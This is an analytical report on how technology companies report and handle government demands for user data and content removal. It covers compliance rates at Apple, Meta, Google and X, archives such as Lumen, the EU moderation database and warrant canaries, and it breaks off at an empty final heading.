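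Apple's 91% compliance rate excludes national security orders, and Apple publishes no equivalent rate for them. By number of accounts, these orders now account for the larger part of what Apple gives the US government. Apple provided content from between 13,500 and 13,999 accounts in response to FISA orders in the first half of 2018, and from at least 77,500 in the second half of 2025. All ordinary American account demands in that later period named a total of 52,948 accounts.

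### Meta, Microsoft and Yahoo

Facebook, now Meta, received at least 25,607 government demands for data on 37,954 accounts in the first half of 2013, nearly half of them from the United States (Robertson, *New Facebook report shows over 25,000 government requests for user data worldwide*). Two years later the total was 41,214 (Statt, *Facebook says government data requests are at their highest level ever*, 2015). In the first half of 2025 it was 374,516, 16% more than in the previous six months (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). India sent the most, and American agencies sent 81,064, or 22%.

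Meta provided data in response to 78.7% of the demands it received in that half-year, according to Voronoi, a data-visualisation site that took the figure from Meta's report. Voronoi wrongly describes this as the share of the requested data that Meta supplied. Like Google, Meta counts a demand as answered if it complied with "all or some" of it.

Meta also announced that gag orders accompanied 77.3% of the American demands, which means it could not tell users about nearly 63,000 demands in six months. Microsoft reported 32% for the following half-year. Some of the same agencies presumably send demands to both companies, so the gap may reflect the kinds of demand each receives or how each defines a gag order. If Meta's figure is right, most of the people whose data American agencies sought from it had no chance to object at the time, even if Meta was willing to warn them.

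Microsoft has published reports every six months since 2013 and, like Google, reports national security orders separately. Microsoft's *When transparency alone isn't enough* introduced the separate reports for the second half of 2014. The rejections and searches that found no data, described earlier, imply that Microsoft complied with about 68% of demands in late 2015 and 66% of those for consumer accounts in late 2025, although it rejected a much larger share of demands in the later period.

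In its first report, Yahoo said it had disclosed data in response to 92% of American demands in the first half of 2013. Apple's rate in the same six months was 81%, and Google's had been 88% in the six months before. The three companies held different data and received different mixtures of demands, so Apple's lower rate doesn't prove that it was firmer. Four years later Facebook's American rate was 85%. Google's had fallen seven points since 2012, to 81%, while its worldwide rate was almost unchanged at 65%, so its rate for other countries had probably begun to catch up.

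### A low rate can mean rejection or an empty search

In every half-year of Apple data above, the company's compliance rate was higher in the United States than worldwide. The rate varies greatly among other countries, for different reasons.

| Apple, account demands, Jul–Dec 2025 | Demands | Apple objected | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16,809 | 18% | 91% |
| Brazil | 3,952 | 8% | 78% |
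| Britain | 3,296 | 0.6% | 88% |
| Germany | 3,121 | 7% | 79% |
| France | 1,106 | 5% | 63% |
| Mainland China | 441 | 0.7% | 88% |
| India | 164 | 60% | 21% |

Apple gave French agencies no data in 404 cases but objected to only 53 of their demands. In at least 351 cases, it gave nothing without objecting, most likely because it had no matching data. India's low compliance rate has more to do with objections, as Apple objected to 99 demands and gave no data in 129 cases. A ranking by compliance rate would put both countries well below Britain, and a reader might assume that Apple was protecting French users from their police.

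Apple complies with demands from Britain and mainland China at the same rate and objects to almost the same tiny share of them, but it gives China the contents of accounts far more often. In late 2025 it provided content in response to 293 of China's 441 demands, compared with five of the 7,523 demands from Britain, Germany and France combined. Such disclosures are normally rare because Apple requires foreign demands for content to comply with US law, which agencies can do through a treaty request. China is an exception, and so is Brazil, which received content in 1,942 cases.

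Apple doesn't explain the Chinese figure in its notes. The company has stored mainland customers' iCloud data in China since 2018, which probably makes it easier for the authorities there to get content, but that can't explain the recent change. In late 2024 Apple received 468 demands from China and provided content 103 times. A year later it received slightly fewer demands and provided content nearly three times as often. Its overall compliance rate in China rose from 68% to 88%, but that rate doesn't show how much more sensitive the data it provided had become.

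The British row is also misleading, because it leaves out a large group of warrants. Since October 2022, an agreement between the British and American governments has let British agencies send certain warrants directly to American companies. Apple reports these in a separate table, in bands of 500 as the law requires. It received between 2,000 and 2,499 warrants for content in the second half of 2025, about a thousand times the number of content disclosures in the British row of the main table. Apple doesn't publish what share it answered.

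Companies also count some foreign demands as American. When a foreign government requests data through a treaty, US authorities obtain an ordinary American warrant or court order, and the company may never learn where the request came from. Apple identified 124 such demands in late 2025 and warns that it may have missed others and counted them as American. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* gives no exact number, explaining that Meta may not know where a request came from.

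The size of demands varies by country as well. Chinese agencies sent Apple 1,260 demands about devices in late 2025, covering 422,030 devices, and Apple provided data in response to 94% of them. Vietnam sent six, covering 19,902 devices. Apple attributes both countries' figures to tax investigations. It answered only one of Vietnam's demands, a compliance rate of 17%, but nobody outside the company knows how many of the 19,902 devices that demand covered.

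### A small company that describes its refusals

Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, received only 44 demands for user information about its sites in the second half of 2025. It provided data in response to 41% of them, about half Apple's worldwide rate, but in the United States the two companies' rates were practically the same. Automattic provided data for 90% of the 20 American demands and none of the 24 from elsewhere. A company that required every foreign agency to go through an American court would produce that pattern even if it never considered whether a particular demand was reasonable.

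The explanations in Automattic's report on its social network Tumblr for the first half of 2024 are more useful than the figures. The report describes individual demands that the company refused. Automattic also publishes how long it takes to send a first reply and a "substantive response", and says the second takes much longer because of back-and-forth with the government concerned. These details give readers some sense of how the company handles a demand, which the larger companies' totals don't. However, Automattic writes the descriptions itself and chooses which ones to publish.

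Google could describe a random sample of the roughly 43,000 demands that yielded no data in six months, since describing each one would be impractical. Small companies receive so few demands that a single case can noticeably shift their rates. One demand shifts the rate by more than two percentage points at Automattic, and by almost five at the AI company Anthropic, which reported receiving 22 demands for data in the same six months.

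### How good the published data are

Google keeps a public log of corrections and changes to its figures. In 2017 it revised the number of accounts affected by FISA orders, and in 2020 it began reporting demands for the data of its business cloud customers. The log is to Google's credit, but it also shows that the figures don't measure exactly the same thing over time, and that a mistake in a national security figure can remain for some time without outsiders being able to spot it.

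Even correct data must be used with care. Kieran Maynard's *Google User Data Requests* combines Google's downloadable files into a single dataset and lists the ways they can be misread. Before the second half of 2014, Google broke down requests by legal instrument only for the United States. For some periods, the files contain both a combined row and separate rows for each instrument, so adding up the whole column may count demands twice. National security figures are given as ranges, which can't be added into a meaningful total.

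Researchers have been more interested in whether transparency reports change anything. Christopher Parsons (2019) studied telecommunications companies' reports in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* and judged them only partly effective. The companies published more detail over time, but their reports didn't necessarily lead governments to reveal more about their own activities. He thought common standards might make the reports easier to compare.

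Ballard and Parsons returned to the question in 2022 and found full details at only three of the phone and internet providers they examined. The large platforms haven't adopted the common standards Parsons hoped for, and Apple, Google and Microsoft still classify unsuccessful demands differently.

Companies can also delay publication. Meta moved to a half-yearly reporting schedule in 2026, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) postponed the user-data figures for the second half of 2025 to the next half-year, although the content-restriction figures for the same period came out on time. Because the reports are voluntary, the company decides when to publish them, and outsiders who wanted to compare Meta's figures for late 2025 with Apple's had to wait. The Global Network Initiative, whose privacy principles Google cited when it published its first report, has recently held a consultation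 on declining engagement with transparency reports.

### Ratings of promises and policies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation began rating companies in 2011 in a guide called *Who Has Your Back*. It awarded stars mainly for public commitments, such as a promise to tell users about government demands. Early editions also gave a star to companies that had fought for their users in court. This star was based on what companies had done rather than what they had promised, but a company could earn it with one lawsuit, even if it had answered thousands of other demands without objecting.

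In the 2017 edition, nine of 26 companies earned all five stars, including WordPress.com. AT&T and Verizon had the lowest scores, with one star each. These ratings have little to do with the figures in the companies' own reports. WordPress.com answered 90% of American demands in late 2025, and nothing suggests that it had broken its promises since 2017. A company can insist on a warrant, warn the user and then hand over everything the warrant covers. AT&T and Verizon were two of the three providers whose reports Ballard and Parsons later found complete, which suggests that companies find it easier to publish how often they comply than to promise to comply less.

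Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that published its first index of technology and telecommunications companies in 2015, uses a longer list of questions. Its researchers look for public evidence of how a company handles government demands, whether it publishes how many it receives, and whether it commits to notifying users. This mostly measures disclosed procedures. A company earns credit for publishing its compliance rate whether that rate is 40% or 95%, so the score can't be used to check the figure. A company whose staff ignore an excellent written procedure would also score well, unless someone made the failure public.

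The Google case illustrates this limitation. Google had published a promise to notify users, and the student from Cornell accused it of breaking that promise over a subpoena from ICE. Neither kind of rating could have detected the alleged breach from Google's policies. It came to light because a user found out about the demand and complained.

### Assessments of sampled cases

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors, comes closest to checking what companies do in practice. An independent assessor periodically examines each member company's internal procedures and reviews a selection of cases, including government demands for user data. The initiative's board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the initiative's principles and is improving over time.

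An assessor who reads a case file can learn things that no transparency report contains, such as whether a lawyer narrowed a demand from a year of emails to a week, or whether the company logged an empty search as a rejection. This is the right kind of evidence for measuring how often companies resist valid demands, but the cases are too few, and not random enough, to estimate a rate. A handful of well-documented disputes could come from a company that resists constantly or from one that resisted only a few times. The public also sees only a summary, so outsiders can't recount the cases.

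Secrecy law also limits what outside assessors can check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned from the initiative in October 2013, after Snowden's leaks. It argued that gag orders prevented the companies from telling other members about US surveillance, so it could no longer vouch for the assessments. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were then going through their first full assessments, and a few months later the initiative found all three compliant with its principles. The assessors may well have been right about everything they were allowed to see, but they could not check how the companies had responded to secret national security orders, which the public most wanted to know about.

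An assessment of this kind does not test whether a company's compliance rate is accurate, because the assessor judges the company's process and does not audit its totals. The initiative could add an audit in which an assessor with access to the files draws 200 demands at random, classifies the company's answers independently and publishes how often the company's own classification was right. That would be enough to tell whether Apple's 15-fold increase in American objections since 2020 came from its lawyers objecting more often or from a change in how it keeps records.

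### Governments' own counts

Subpoenas and search warrants make up most of the demands that technology companies report, but no American authority publishes a national total of those sent to the companies. Thousands of police forces and prosecutors' offices issue them separately. A government count would be the most natural check on the companies' own figures. If the police recorded sending Google 1,000 demands and Google recorded receiving 700, for example, someone would have to explain the difference.

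The federal courts publish an annual count of wiretap orders, but it covers every kind of provider and mostly concerns phones, so it can't be used to verify Apple's count of one wiretap order for account data in the second half of 2025. The U.S. Code also requires the attorney general to report to Congress on companies' voluntary emergency disclosures to the Justice Department. That report leaves out disclosures to local police, so it can't be used to verify Apple's count of 1,143 American emergency requests either.

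National security is the area where both companies and the government publish figures. Apple reported between 0 and 499 national security letters for each half of 2025, so it received at most 998, or roughly a tenth of the number the FBI issues in a year. That share is plausible, but almost any share would be, and the reporting bands are so wide that Apple could have miscounted by hundreds without contradicting the government's figures.

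FISA figures are no easier to match. ODNI counts the targets of Section 702 surveillance, about 350,000 in 2025, while Apple counts accounts. One target may have several accounts, with Apple and with other companies, and Apple's figure doesn't separate Section 702 from the rest of the Act. The two numbers are compatible. Both have risen in recent years, and Apple's has risen a great deal, but the shared trend is weak confirmation because they count different things.

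The strongest confirmation comes from individual documents. In its report for the first half of 2025, Meta published 14 national security letters for which the government had lifted the gag order, together with the government's letters of authorisation. Readers can confirm from these that the demands existed and see what the FBI asked for. But 14 letters are far too few to test Meta's totals. Even a complete government count of demands would verify only how many a company received, because the agencies don't publish how often the company refused.

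## Statistics on content removal

Outsiders can count some of a company's concessions on content removal without relying on its reports, because anyone can find a blocked post. When a company hands over a user's emails, by contrast, only the company and the agency see it. If Twitter, now called X, withholds a post in Turkey, a reader in Istanbul can't open it but a reader in New York can. Twitter also attached a list of countries to each withheld post, which researchers could download with it.

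Researchers can't count a company's refusals by checking which posts are still visible. If a post is still visible in Turkey, Twitter may have rejected a Turkish demand to remove it, or the government may never have noticed the post.

### Counting withheld posts from outside

*A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (2021) collected 583,437 withheld tweets by 155,715 users from 2012 to 2020. The tweets came from an archive that holds 1% of all tweets, so the full number was presumably many times larger. Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia accounted for 98% of the withholding.

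Japan is missing from that list, although it sends Twitter more removal demands than any other country. According to X's *Removal Requests* (2022), Japan sent half of all demands in the second half of 2021, and 96% of its demands cited laws on financial crime, drugs or prostitution. Twitter checked every reported post against its own rules before considering local law, so when it acted on a Japanese demand, it probably tended to delete the post or suspend the account worldwide. Neither action leaves a country label, so counting labels would miss most of what Twitter did for the Japanese authorities.

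Twitter also doesn't publish when it withheld a tweet. *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine* (2023) found 56,512 withheld tweets, 0.22% of its sample, across 33 countries. About a tenth of the tweets withheld in Russia came from Ukraine. Without dates, the study couldn't establish how many of these blocks resulted from the war.

*State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (Çetinkaya and Elmas, 2025) worked around this by finding the point after which every tweet from an account was withheld. It compared 197 such accounts with 197 others with similar follower counts. In the 30 days after withholding, the blocked accounts gained 15 followers a day, down from 140, and their typical retweets fell from 24 to 18. The comparison accounts' follower gains fell only from 65 to 56 a day, and their retweets didn't change. Matching on follower counts alone is crude,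 since the two groups may have differed in topic and language, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of almost 90% in follower gains.

By contrast, 38 Russian state-linked accounts that Twitter blocked across the EU and Britain in 2022 showed no statistically significant change overall, and some with audiences elsewhere kept growing.

Withholding a post in one country leaves it up in the rest of the world, but this is a narrow concession only if many of the post's readers are elsewhere. In March 2025 X withheld the account of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in Turkey. He had 10 million followers. If most of them were in Turkey, the block gave the Turkish government nearly as much as a worldwide deletion would have.

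### Lumen, an archive of the demands

Lumen, a project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, collects copies of the removal demands themselves. Wendy Seltzer founded it in 2002 under the name Chilling Effects, and it first focused on American copyright notices. Companies such as Google send it copies voluntarily. Harvard Law School has reported that the collection holds about 35 million notices.

A company's summary table might show that Turkey sent 9,364 demands in six months. A copy of one demand can show which court issued it, which posts it named and which law it cited. A reader can then judge whether the demand was defective, and check whether the company blocked the posts by trying to open them from inside and outside the country. Lumen, which publishes such copies, warns that it doesn't authenticate them or assess whether their claims are valid.

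The main weakness of the Lumen archive is that companies choose what to send. In its report for late 2021, Twitter described publishing copies of the demands that had led it to withhold content, where the law allowed. But Adam Holland, who manages Lumen, thought the company had sent "a copy of everything they've received", according to Techdirt's *Twitter Abruptly Stops Reporting On Gov't Requests*.

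The numbers support the company's version. Twitter reported 47,572 removal demands for the second half of 2021, but journalists found about 900 government demands in Lumen for the twelve months before October 2022. Japan wasn't among the top three countries in the Lumen sample. An archive that consists mostly of demands Twitter met will contain few refusals, regardless of who owns the company.

### The 971 demands after the sale

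After Elon Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022, the company stopped publishing its usual reports, but its automated submissions to Lumen continued. The news site Rest of World counted them, and The Wire's *Under Musk, Twitter Is Complying With Almost All Government Takedown and Data Demands* gives the results for the six months to 27 April 2023. Of 971 demands, including some for user data, Twitter reported meeting 808 in full and 154 in part. It recorded no outcome for the other nine and reported no refusals.

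In the year before the sale, Twitter fully met 440 demands (50%) and partly met 377 (42%), according to Al Jazeera's *Twitter fulfilling more government censorship requests under Musk*. Full compliance rose to 83% after the sale, but refusals had already been rare in this sample, with three in the last six months under the old owners and five in the six months before that. Full and partial compliance together rose only from 92% to 99%. The main change in these records is that Twitter narrowed fewer demands, which had been its most common form of resistance.

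The mix of countries making demands also changed. Turkey's share rose from 27% to 51%, and Germany, previously outside the top three, sent 26%. If Twitter had always fully met every Turkish and German demand and less than a third of everyone else's, this change could have produced nearly all of the rise without any change in policy. This assumption is extreme, but ruling it out would require the earlier rates for each country, which neither article gives.

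The figures for India are some evidence against it. Twitter fully met 44 of India's 50 demands after the sale, whereas Techdirt reports that in late 2021 it met only 20% of India's demands, fully or partly. The figures are only roughly comparable because the 2021 figure includes refusals that Lumen would probably never have received.

Twitter's submissions stopped on 15 April 2023, so the six-month count covers about five and a half months. The company told Lumen that it was reviewing its data-sharing policies.

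### The company's own series

Twitter's tables cover far more demands than the small Lumen sample. Their compliance rate for late 2021 was 51%, including partial removals. This is not directly comparable to the 50% rate in the Lumen sample, which counts only full compliance.

The figure for early 2020 comes from X's *Legal Demands* (2021) and the one for early 2021 from The Japan Times (2022). The later figures come from X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* and *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*.

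| Twitter/X, worldwide | Removal demands | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2020 | 42,220 | 31% |
| Jan–Jun 2021 | about 43,000 | 54% |
| Jul–Dec 2021 | 47,572 | 51% |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 72,703 | 71% |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 97,006 | 82% |

The rate rose by 23 points in a single year under Twitter's old management, more than the 20-point rise between late 2021 and early 2024 that critics of the new owner usually cite. Some of the earlier rise may reflect an unusually low starting point, since Twitter said the pandemic had affected its operations in early 2020. Even so, it shows that the rate could move a long way without a change of owner.

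Almost all of the rise in the worldwide compliance rate from 2021 to early 2024 came from Japan. In late 2021 Twitter met 44% of Japanese demands, according to Techdirt. Japan sent half of all demands, so Twitter must have met about 58% of the rest. In early 2024 X acted on 79% of Japanese demands and 57% of the rest, and Japan's share of all demands had grown to 64%. If X had still been meeting only 44% of Japanese demands, its worldwide rate would have been about 49%, slightly lower than before the sale.

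X may well have become more willing to comply with the Japanese authorities, but if their demands were still mostly about fraud, drugs and prostitution, the rise is weak evidence about political censorship. Rates in individual countries could also have changed even though the combined rate elsewhere was stable. Russia, for example, sent 18% of all demands in late 2021, but the 2024 reports don't list it separately.

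The rise during 2024 was much broader.

| X, removal demands | Jan–Jun 2024 | Acted on | Jul–Dec 2024 | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 46,648 | 79% | 69,186 | 84% |
| Turkey | 9,364 | 68% | 11,107 | 86% |
| South Korea | 5,889 | 73% | 1,835 | 90% |
| European Union | 2,458 | 80% | 3,831 | 90% |
| All others | 8,345 | 26% | 11,047 | 63% |

X acted on a larger share of demands from every group. The overall rate rose by eleven points, but the change in the mix of demands would have raised it by less than one point if each group's rate had stayed at its early 2024 level. Outside Japan, the rate rose from 57% to 78% in six months.

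### Owner, staff, governments or counting

Musk's statements support the view that his ownership mattered. In April 2023 he told the BBC that the company would obey the law rather than have its staff go to prison. Two months later, according to Quartz, he said that Twitter "doesn't have a choice but to obey local governments". Before Musk bought it, Twitter had said that its policy was generally to leave up newsworthy content and protected political speech.

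The timing is harder to explain by a new policy adopted at the sale in October 2022. Such a policy should have raised the rate outside Japan by early 2024, but the company's tables show no rise by then. The broad rise came about two years after the sale, in a half-year when X also gave in to Brazil's courts.

Staff cuts are hard to separate from the change of owner, because Musk made them. Al Jazeera reports that he cut the workforce by 80% and eliminated the human rights team. According to Coda Story's *From Turkey to India, Twitter offers censorship on demand*, he fired most of the people who worked out which government demands were legitimate. Accepting a demand takes less work than arguing with it, so a smaller team might well stop narrowing demands, which is the change in the Lumen records. But it might also leave demands unanswered, which would lower the compliance rate. The cuts came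 within months of the sale, so the same timing problem applies to them. X's handling of user-data demands doesn't suggest a general collapse, since the share it answered fell only from 53% to 51% during 2024.

More demands from Turkey and India can't explain the worldwide rise in X's compliance rate. Without Turkey's demands, the rate in early 2024 would still have been 71%. Twitter used to reject most Indian demands, so receiving more of them and treating them the same way would have lowered the worldwide rate. Government demands did increase, but the increase began before Musk bought the company. *Stark increase in government takedown requests in Lumen* (Tewari, 2022) described it three months before he took over.

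A change in how removals were counted is the hardest explanation to rule out. The 2024 reports give the number of "cases actioned" without defining the term. Twitter's earlier rate combined withheld posts, withheld accounts and anything it removed under its own rules after a government pointed it out. Twitter added this last group partway through the series. Before that, it reported only whether it withheld the content or did nothing.

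Automattic's figures for Tumblr show how much a compliance rate can depend on what it counts. In the first half of 2025, Tumblr removed content after 85% of government takedown demands, but only 4% led it to remove something solely because of the demand. The rest of the removed content apparently broke Tumblr's own rules. Tumblr's compliance rate could therefore be 85% or 4%, depending on whether it measures how often governments get content removed or how often the company defers to them.

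Twitter's old reports also counted demands about verified journalists and news outlets separately, which came closer to measuring resistance. In the second half of 2021, governments sent 326 of these demands, concerning 349 accounts, and Twitter withheld 17 posts. India sent 114 of the demands and Turkey 78. The 2024 reports have no such figures, so readers can't tell whether the worldwide increase extends to these demands, where a refusal matters most.

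X probably became more compliant under Musk. The Lumen records show less narrowing, and the 2024 rise occurred in every group of countries. But the size of the change is uncertain, and the worldwide rate alone doesn't show that the sale caused it.

### India and the figures for 2025 and 2026

In an appeal against a ruling that upheld Sahyog, an Indian government portal for takedown orders, X said it had received 29,118 Indian demands in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91% (BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*). Twitter's compliance rate in India was 20% in late 2021. A company has reason to present a high rate to a judge, so that it looks law-abiding, and a low rate when it wants to appeal to users.

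The number of demands is also odd, because it is more than two and a half times what X reported in the previous six months for all the countries in its "others" group, which includes India. Either Indian demands multiplied or X counted something different. *Centre issued 62 takedown orders in April, May* (Sharma, 2025) reports that X said in the same litigation that India had issued 62 emergency blocking orders in April and May 2025, covering 12,000 web addresses and 10,500 accounts. Counting addresses instead of orders would make the total for those two months almost 200 times as large.

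Google reports both the number of requests and the number of items they cover. It received 4,006 requests from India in the first half of 2026, covering 65,091 items, according to IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). It removed 19,883 items for breaking local law and 1,415 under its own policies, or about a third of the total. It took no action on 19,402 and lacked enough information to act on another 17,473. Google's removal rate can't be compared directly with X's 91% to measure resistance, because X's figure covers whole demands and a different year. Google's categories are more useful than its total because they separate decisions to leave something up from demands too vague to process.

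In August 2026 Musk announced that X would show users any censorship that governments required. IANS's *X will make govt content takedown requests more transparent* (2026) put X's compliance with government requests under his ownership at 83% to 98.8%. Those numbers match Al Jazeera's 2023 count, which gave the lower rate for full compliance and the higher one for full and partial compliance combined, so they aren't evidence about 2026.

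The following month, X began telling users when local law had reduced the visibility of their posts (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). According to *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (Begeek, 2026), the tool also names the country that asked, but it works only for some accounts and presents the information in a raw data format that is hard to read. Researchers could learn from these records by collecting them from many volunteers, though the records would cover only restrictions X had imposed. Meta tells users which authority asked for a restriction, except in seven places, including India, Brazil and Hong Kong.

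### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a post to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the territory and duration of the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, and the law or rule that the post broke, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets out. Platforms also send these statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database could in principle contain a row for each post that a platform blocked only in France, including the French law the platform applied.

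Such rows are a tiny part of the database. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms attributed 99.8% of the decisions to their own terms of service and 0.2% to illegal content. Google Shopping submitted more than half of the statements, and X submitted 0.03%.

Those labels understate the role of law, because a platform doesn't have to decide whether a post is illegal if it already breaks the platform's rules. They also make companies hard to compare. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found 408,400 decisions that YouTube had explicitly based on illegality in 2024, but 8,613 from Facebook. Different labelling habits probably account for much of that gap. The study left out X because of suspicious patterns in its data.

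Even with better labels, the database would not record whether platforms resist government demands. Article 17 of the Act, which requires the statements, exempts formal orders from national authorities, which platforms count in separate periodic reports. Platforms also file a statement only when they restrict something, so the database omits demands they refuse. It is more useful for studying how quickly platforms act, because it gives the dates of each post and of the platform's decision, which Twitter's country labels never did.

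## What warrant canaries reveal

Some companies try to get around gag orders with a *warrant canary*, a regularly renewed statement that no secret order has arrived. If one arrives, the company stops renewing the statement, and users must infer why. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners used to detect carbon monoxide, which made the birds ill before it affected people.

*What is a warrant canary?*, a 2014 guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the example of an internet provider that reports every six months that it has received no national security letters. If a report omits that line, readers may infer that the FBI has sent the provider one. Librarians had used the same method earlier, according to Just Security's *Twitter’s First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question*. They put up signs that said the FBI had not been there and told visitors to watch for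 the signs' removal.

A canary can cover any demand that comes with a gag order, including one to an AI company. Its meaning depends on its wording. Apple's canary covered orders under one section of one Act. The canary of rsync.net, a storage company, covered every warrant, search and seizure, so an ordinary police search would have ended it.

### Whether a government can force a company to lie

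A gag order only requires silence. The government would have to make a company publish something false to keep its canary going after an order arrives. EFF argues that a company may truthfully report that it has received no orders, because a gag order takes effect only once it is served. After that, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. American courts have sometimes upheld compulsory statements, such as health warnings on cigarette packs, but have tended to require that the statements be true. EFF knew of no ruling that upheld compelled false speech.

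Wexler (2014) argues in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* that forcing a company to publish a false canary should face strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means. The government would probably struggle to show narrow tailoring, because it already lets companies report national security orders in bands such as 0–249 and could offer a band instead of demanding a lie. But Wexler concedes that the government could reply that a change from 0 to 0–249 would reveal the first order.

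Sceptics expect judges to care more about why the company took the canary down, which was to tell users what the gag order forbade it to tell them. The security expert Bruce Schneier never believed the trick would work. In *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries* (2015), he wrote that he could easily imagine a secret warrant that also banned the company from triggering its canary. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had spoken to expected removing a canary to have the same legal consequences as announcing the order.

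No court is publicly known to have decided whether the government can force a company to keep up a false canary. Judge Robert Sack wrote in 2011 that the Constitution may limit compelled speech more strictly than compelled silence, but he was writing separately in a case that didn't involve canaries. Twitter's 2014 suit over publishing exact counts didn't raise the question either, because it concerned a company's right to report zero truthfully. Just Security warns that the government would probably try to compel a false canary only when it had a strong case for secrecy, and that the company wouldn't know the facts behind that case. The first ruling could therefore come from a case that unusually favours the government.

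Australia has restricted some canaries by statute. A 2015 law makes it an offence to disclose information about the "existence or non-existence" of a journalist information warrant, which agencies need to search a journalist's phone and internet records for a source. The provision Schneier quotes covers only that type of warrant, though he describes it as outlawing canaries entirely. A 1995 law used the same words about interception warrants. Companies in Australia can't rely on the American argument, because it depends on the First Amendment.

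### Apple, Reddit and SpiderOak

In November 2013 Apple stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect phone records in bulk. In September 2014 journalists noticed that this statement was missing from Apple's later reports, and some suspected that Apple had received an order. Wexler thought this was probably a false alarm caused by a change in Apple's reporting format.

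The government's reporting rules suggest another innocent explanation. According to Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie*, a company that has received one kind of national security order can't announce that it has never received another kind. Apple may have had to drop its sentence about Section 215 because it had received a different kind of order, perhaps years earlier. It still stated that it had received no orders for bulk data.

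Reddit's canary was broader. In January 2015 it stated that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information, and that it would try to let the public know if it did. Its next annual report, published in March 2016, omitted this statement. Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, wrote that Reddit had received a national security letter, but a FISA order could equally explain the omission. Just Security said only that Reddit had "probably" received a national security request. That seems right, because Reddit published the rest of its report as usual and was unlikely to have forgotten a statement that had attracted so much attention the year before.

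The alarm over SpiderOak, an encrypted backup service, was more confusing. On 3 August 2018 the company announced that it was replacing its canary with a transparency report and linked to a final version of the old statement. The canary reportedly vanished that weekend and then came back. Boing Boing (2018) wrote that the canary had "worked exactly as it was supposed to".

SpiderOak gave practical reasons for ending its warrant canary, which the technology site PiunikaWeb quoted. Three employees in different parts of the world had to sign each canary with keys that they kept on offline machines. Publication could be a day or two late, which worried users, and people had begun to question whether canaries worked at all. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, thought that SpiderOak had either received a national security letter and now had to pretend otherwise, or had completely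 misunderstood what a canary was for.

A SpiderOak employee replied in the comments that nobody had removed the canary, except for a few minutes while updating it. Another commenter objected that he had not denied that the company had received a national security letter (NSL). Sixteen minutes later the employee wrote: "We have not received a NSL, warrant, or subpoena." Some readers doubted that he would know, since recipients of earlier letters had been unable to tell their own staff.

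The innocent explanation still seems more likely. As one customer pointed out in the same comments, SpiderOak could have warned its users by letting the canary expire. If the legal theory behind canaries is right, the government couldn't have forced the company to publish a denial. But the change did leave users with less assurance. SpiderOak warns in its *Transparency Report* that it "might not be able to inform you" of a secret subpoena. If the table leaves out secret demands, a zero there doesn't rule one out, whereas the canary was meant to.

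### Canary Watch

The one systematic attempt to track canaries lasted about a year. EFF launched Canary Watch in 2015 with the Freedom of the Press Foundation, New York University's law school, the Calyx Institute and Harvard's Berkman Center. The site listed eleven canaries at launch, fifty within four months and almost seventy when the partners closed it in May 2016. Interest was then at its height, and web searches for the term had grown about tenfold in a month, probably because of Reddit. EFF said that the project had achieved its goals and that no court or government had asked it to stop.

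EFF drew less encouraging lessons from the project. Almost every canary was different. Companies published them as plain text, PDFs or images, and renewed them anywhere from daily to once a year. Some never renewed them. Some companies made small wording changes that were hard to interpret, moved canaries to new addresses without warning or posted updates days or weeks late. Some canaries disappeared and later returned unchanged. All this caused many false alarms, and the lack of a standard format made automatic monitoring difficult.

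### How often a vanished canary means an order

EFF didn't publish a false alarm rate, but a hypothetical example shows how much that rate matters. Suppose 2,000 companies publish canaries, 5% of them receive a secret order in a given year, and all 100 of those companies take their canaries down. If 15% of the other 1,900 let theirs lapse by accident, another 285 canaries disappear, and only 26% of the 385 missing canaries indicate a secret order. If the accidental rate is 1%, just 19 lapse by accident, and the share that indicate an order rises to 84%.

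In general, if a share *p* of companies receives an order and a share *f* of the others lets the canary lapse, then:

chance that a vanished canary means an order = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The result depends on how common orders are as well as on how careful companies are.

| Companies that receive an order | Others whose canary lapses by accident | Chance that a vanished canary means an order |
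|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 26% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 1% | 15% | 6% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |

For many small companies, 5% a year may be too high. Even Automattic, a well-known company, reported no national security requests from January 2020 through June 2025.

The calculation also assumes that every order leads to removal. A company might keep its canary up because it fears prosecution or because a secret court has ordered it to. If only half of the 100 companies with orders took their canaries down, orders would explain 15% of disappearances at the higher accidental rate, instead of 26%. About 3% of the canaries still up would be false, compared with none if every company with an order removed its canary.

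Some changes to a warrant canary are much less likely to be accidental than a missed update. In 2015 Pinterest replaced the "0" in its national security figures with "0–249" and began reporting them every six months instead of quarterly. The law lets companies that have received orders report in that band and on that schedule. EFF saw a "strong implication" that Pinterest had received an order, since it could otherwise have kept reporting zero.

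### Canaries in 2025 and 2026

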